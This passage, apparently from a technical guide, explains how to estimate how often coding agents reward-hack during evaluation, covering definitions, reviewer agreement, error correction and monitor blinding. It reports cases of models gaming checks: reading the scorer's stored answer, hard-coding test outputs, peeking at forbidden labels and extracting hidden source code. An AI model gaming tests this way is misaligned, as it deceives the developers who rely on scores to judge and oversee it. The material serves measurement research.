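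Some hacks take little expertise to spot. In one run that METR describes, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code instead searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it, and a comment in the code explained the trick. When an agent doesn't explain itself, METR's reviewers may need to know the task and read the code closely, because a very high score can come from a clever optimisation or a brittle hack. METR expects this judgement to get harder as models improve, and warns that it may lose confidence in its manual review.

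Other cases stay unclear even to someone who understands every line. On a task about programming contests, o3 often assumed that its environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted these runs as hacks because training may have instilled the habit, but conceded that this may not really be cheating. It left another task, Restricted MLM, out of its tally. Its instructions allowed only a few operations from a software library, and models often scored very well by using forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether the models broke the rule to score higher or had forgotten it.

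The definition used for the example run counts the search for missing answers as a failed attempt. It doesn't settle how to classify the forbidden operations, because that depends on what the agent was trying to do.

### How far a definition can move the rate

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems and test files that the agents could read and edit. On 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded test answers in 2.1% of attempts. In another 20.7% it submitted a "heuristic solution", which might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues class this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) use a broader definition,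 with 54 kinds of hack that include degenerate implementations and flooding code with comments. A reviewer who also counted heuristic solutions as reward hacking would report a rate of 22.8% for the same attempts, about eleven times as high.

Gabor and colleagues found that it is also unclear what counts as a hack on many problems with broken tests. In nine other problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or violated the problem's own rules, and for some of these an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding answers or changing the tests. Claude Code hard-coded answers in three of the nine.

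A definition of reward hacking can also depend on what the agent did or on whether it worked. *BAITBENCH* includes a task with random labels, where no honest method can beat 50% accuracy. Agents often read the test labels directly, which the task instructions forbade, and used them to compare candidate models. Under the judges' instructions, reading labels wasn't a hack in itself if the submitted solution didn't carry the leak. Even with this rule, one language-model judge found hacks in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

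Reviewers can avoid some of this by recording the act and the outcome separately. Jiang and colleagues label whether the final files contain a shortcut and whether that shortcut passed the visible tests while failing hidden ones. In 150 of their trajectories, the code contained a shortcut but passed the hidden tests too. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts hacks by the act but also records whether each solution was correct, so readers can work out the other count. A developer who has both records can change its definition of a hack later without repeating the reviews.

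METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the treatment of cheating runs after reviewers have identified them. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Besides the two time horizons quoted earlier, METR calculated a third by discarding the cheating runs:

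| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it isn't a neutral choice.

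A developer faces a similar choice about how to count trajectories that reviewers can't classify. In the square-root design, counting two unclear trajectories in the low band as hacks rather than non-hacks changes the estimate by 0.33 points, about twice the standard error. The developer should let reviewers answer "unclear" and report the estimate with those trajectories counted each way.

### How often reviewers agree

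There are few published measurements of how well people agree on reward hacks. Deshpande and colleagues had three software engineers independently judge coding trajectories that a model had written to contain or avoid particular hacks. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The engineers' kappa was 0.776 for whether a trajectory contained a hack and 0.820 for the type of hack. They rejected more of the generated samples in subjective categories, such as making code look less complex than it is.

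Jiang and colleagues report higher agreement, 97.0% with a kappa of 0.94 on 305 trajectories, but this is agreement between people and the dataset's own labels, not among the people themselves. The people did not see the labels while working, but they had help from a language model.

Agreement between human annotators varies widely on related tasks. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators agreed on 195 of 200 recordings of web-browsing agents. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between agents, pairs of paid online annotators agreed on only 68% of transcripts for one part of the form and 76% for the other, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.14. The form's wording was part of the problem. One question asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The automated scorer counted offers made at any point in the conversation, but the annotators consistently stopped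 counting once the other agent had rejected the proposal. Adding annotators would not have resolved this difference, though a clearer question might have.

Kappa also depends on how common the hacks are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of hacks, wrongly flag 0.5% of honest trajectories, and make their mistakes independently. If half the trajectories are hacks, they agree on 90.5% of them and kappa is 0.81. At the example run's prevalence of 1%, they agree on 98.8% and kappa is only 0.58. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) calls this the prevalence paradox and reports kappas slightly below zero between a model and human annotators on rare violations, despite high raw agreement.

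A developer therefore can't tell from a published kappa how far off the estimated prevalence will be. In a sample that is half hacks, a kappa of 0.776 is consistent both with reviewers who catch 87% of hacks and never raise a false alarm, and with reviewers who misjudge 6% of hacks and 6% of non-hacks. In the example run, the first group would report a prevalence of 0.87% and the second 6.8%.

### How 1.00% becomes 1.40%

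Let r be the reviewers' sensitivity and f their false positive rate. The share of trajectories that they call hacks, m, averages

m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If r = 90%, f = 0.5% and the true prevalence is 1.00%, the hacks reviewers catch contribute 0.90 percentage points to the reported prevalence and false positives contribute 0.495, for a total of about 1.40%. In a uniform sample of 1,000 trajectories, reviewers would on average catch nine hacks, miss one and wrongly flag about five clean trajectories.

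The two kinds of mistake matter so unequally because there are 99 honest trajectories for every hack. Missing a tenth of the hacks can't change the estimate by more than a tenth. Dobi and colleagues express the relative error as

f / p − (1 − r + f)

The second part is bounded, but f / p grows without limit as hacks become rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all positive verdicts wrong. False positives and missed hacks cancel at a prevalence of f / (1 − r + f), which is 4.8% for these reviewers. Above that prevalence, they report too few hacks. In the high band of the example run, they would report 31.8% instead of the true 35%.

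False positives also make progress look smaller than it is. If engineers halved the true prevalence to 0.50%, the reported figure would fall by only a third, to 0.95%. A run with no hacks would still have a reported prevalence of 0.50%.

A false positive rate of 0.5% may be optimistic for a single review. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers' decisions with labels settled by experts. In one policy area, taking the majority of three reviews instead of one lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the harmless items. Those test items may be harder to judge than everyday content. At Pinterest, false positives are usually content that comes close to violating policy, and the same is probably true of many trajectories that look like hacks.

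### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the developer knows r and f, the bias is easy to remove. Collecting the terms in p gives m = f + (r − f) × p, and solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example run it gives

(0.01395 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.0100

which is the true prevalence of 1.00%.

The correction costs precision. Reviewer mistakes raise the standard error of a uniform sample's reported prevalence from 0.315 to 0.371 points, and dividing by r − f raises it to 0.414. The developer also has to estimate r and f. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

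[ Var(m) + p² × Var(r) + (1 − p)² × Var(f) ] / (r − f)²

Because p² is tiny, errors in the estimate of r barely affect the corrected estimate, while errors in f affect it almost in full. If the developer estimates r from 100 known hacks and f from 1,000 known honest trajectories, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.48 points. With only 200 honest trajectories, the standard error is 0.69 points, which is larger than the uncorrected estimate's typical total error of 0.54 points. Even then, the uncorrected interval would be misleading because it leaves out the bias.

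Pinterest therefore applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. Pinterest's main labeller is a language model that people check, but the rule also applies to human reviewers. In the example run, f is 0.5%, more than a third of the measured 1.40%, so the developer should apply the correction. To stay below the threshold at a prevalence of 1%, reviewers would need a false positive rate under about 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that would take 3,000 honest trajectories with no false alarms, which is three times the whole review budget.

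### Where to measure the error rates

To measure r and f, the developer needs some trajectories with settled verdicts, for instance from the engineers who built the environment. Testing reviewers on known hacks would probably make the measured sensitivity too high, because known hacks, like those in the MALT dataset from METR (2025), tend to be the recognisable ones.

Dobi and colleagues take the test items from the same probability sample as the estimate and apply the same weights, because error rates can vary with the risk score. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of honest trajectories in the high band, where much of the honest work looks suspicious, 2% in the middle and 0.2% in the low. Their false positive rate across the whole run is 0.40%, and with 90% sensitivity they would report a prevalence of 1.30%. But the square-root design over-samples the upper bands, so the unweighted false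 positive rate among the honest trajectories they read is 1.38%. Correcting the reported prevalence with the unweighted rate gives −0.09%, while correcting it with the weighted rate gives 1.00%.

No test set can reveal a mistake that the experts share with the reviewers. If nobody on the team recognises an exploit, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected estimate too low.

### Second readings where the weights are large

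Weighting magnifies individual mistakes. Under the square-root design, one false positive in the low band adds 0.163 points to the estimate, because it represents about 3,270 trajectories, while one in the high band adds 0.009 points. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 reviews if reviewers catch 90% of hacks and wrongly flag 0.5% of honest trajectories in every band.

| Score band | Real hacks reported | False positives | Share of positives that are false | Points added by false positives |
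| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 68.4 | 0.7 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Middle | 5.2 | 1.1 | 18% | 0.04 |
| Low | 0.6 | 2.8 | 83% | 0.45 |

Five out of six positive verdicts in the low band are wrong, and these errors account for nearly all of the bias. They also raise the standard error from 0.169 to 0.316 points, which eliminates the design's advantage over an error-free uniform sample.

Every positive verdict in the low band is therefore worth a second reading. If the developer counts a low-band trajectory as a hack only when both readers do, and their mistakes are independent, the average estimate falls from 1.40% to 0.94%. The typical total error, including bias, falls from 0.51 to 0.17 points. This takes about three extra readings. Reading every trajectory three times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the sample to 333 trajectories, and sampling error alone would be 0.29 points.

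As with two monitors, two readers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If the second reader misses half of the false positives, the average estimate is 1.16%, still much closer to the true value than 1.40%. A third reader who knows the environment could settle the disputed cases.

Rechecking only the positives can lower the estimate but never raise it, so the team should set the rule before it sees any results. Rereading the roughly 548 low-band trajectories that the reviewers cleared would be fairer but very inefficient, because it would find about one missed hack for every 16 samples of that size. If the developer also applies the Rogan-Gladen correction, r and f must describe the whole procedure, including the second reading.

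### Hiding the monitor's score

A reviewer who sees a suspicion score of 0.02 may skim the trajectory, and one who sees 0.95 may keep looking until something resembles a hack. The verdicts would then partly reproduce the monitor's scores, which they are meant to check. If reviewers who can see the scores overlook half the hacks in the low band but judge the other bands correctly, a monitor that flags the high and middle bands would appear to catch 95% of all hacks when it catches 90%.

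*AURA-Eval* (2026), a study of how agents handle risk, describes a workable procedure. Annotators first agreed on the definitions, which stayed on screen while they worked. Three annotators then labelled each sample independently, without seeing the model judges' labels. The researchers dropped eight samples as ambiguous. Dropping them is reasonable for a benchmark, but a prevalence estimate should still account for ambiguous trajectories because they are part of the run.

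The team should also hide the first verdict from the second reader, and include some cleared trajectories among those sent for a second reading so that the second reader can't infer the verdict from being asked.

Hiding everything can make review harder, because the monitor's explanation can point a reviewer to the one relevant command in a novel-length transcript. A reviewer could record a verdict without the monitor's help, then read the explanation and record a second one. The developer would choose in advance which of the two to use throughout, and the difference between them would show how much the monitor influences reviewers.

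### Trajectories nobody finished

Some trajectories never get a verdict, and long ones are the most likely to go unread. Automated reviews can be incomplete too. For *Incident-Arena* (2026), four language-model judges were supposed to score 3,000 trials, but only 2,272 received scores from all four because the model providers refused some requests. If working exploits are more likely to trigger refusals, the trials without all four scores will contain a higher proportion of hacks than the rest.

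As position three showed, post-stratification by score corrects for such gaps only if finished and unfinished trajectories in the same band have the same hack rate. Long transcripts can violate this condition. Suppose a fifth of the trajectories in the example run's high band are very long, and 60% of those are hacks, compared with about 29% of the rest. If reviewers finish only half of the long ones, post-stratifying by score band gives an overall hack rate of 0.94% instead of 1.00%.

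Splitting the high band by length corrects the estimate if the same condition holds among the long trajectories. It can't help if reviewers finished none of them, because no verdicts can then stand in for the missing ones. The developer can still calculate limits by assuming first that none of the long trajectories in the high band are hacks, then that all are. This gives a range of 0.76% to 1.16%, not counting sampling error.

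A better remedy is to draw a random sample of the unfinished trajectories and have someone read those to the end, however long it takes. If 22 long trajectories in the high band are unfinished, the team can read 10 chosen at random and count each one 2.2 times. This works even when reviewers skipped the hardest cases, because the new sample comes from the cases they skipped.

Low-band trajectories should come first in any such effort. Each unfinished one could be a hack that accounts for 0.163 points of prevalence, so ten of them leave a possible gap of 1.63 points, which is more than the true prevalence.
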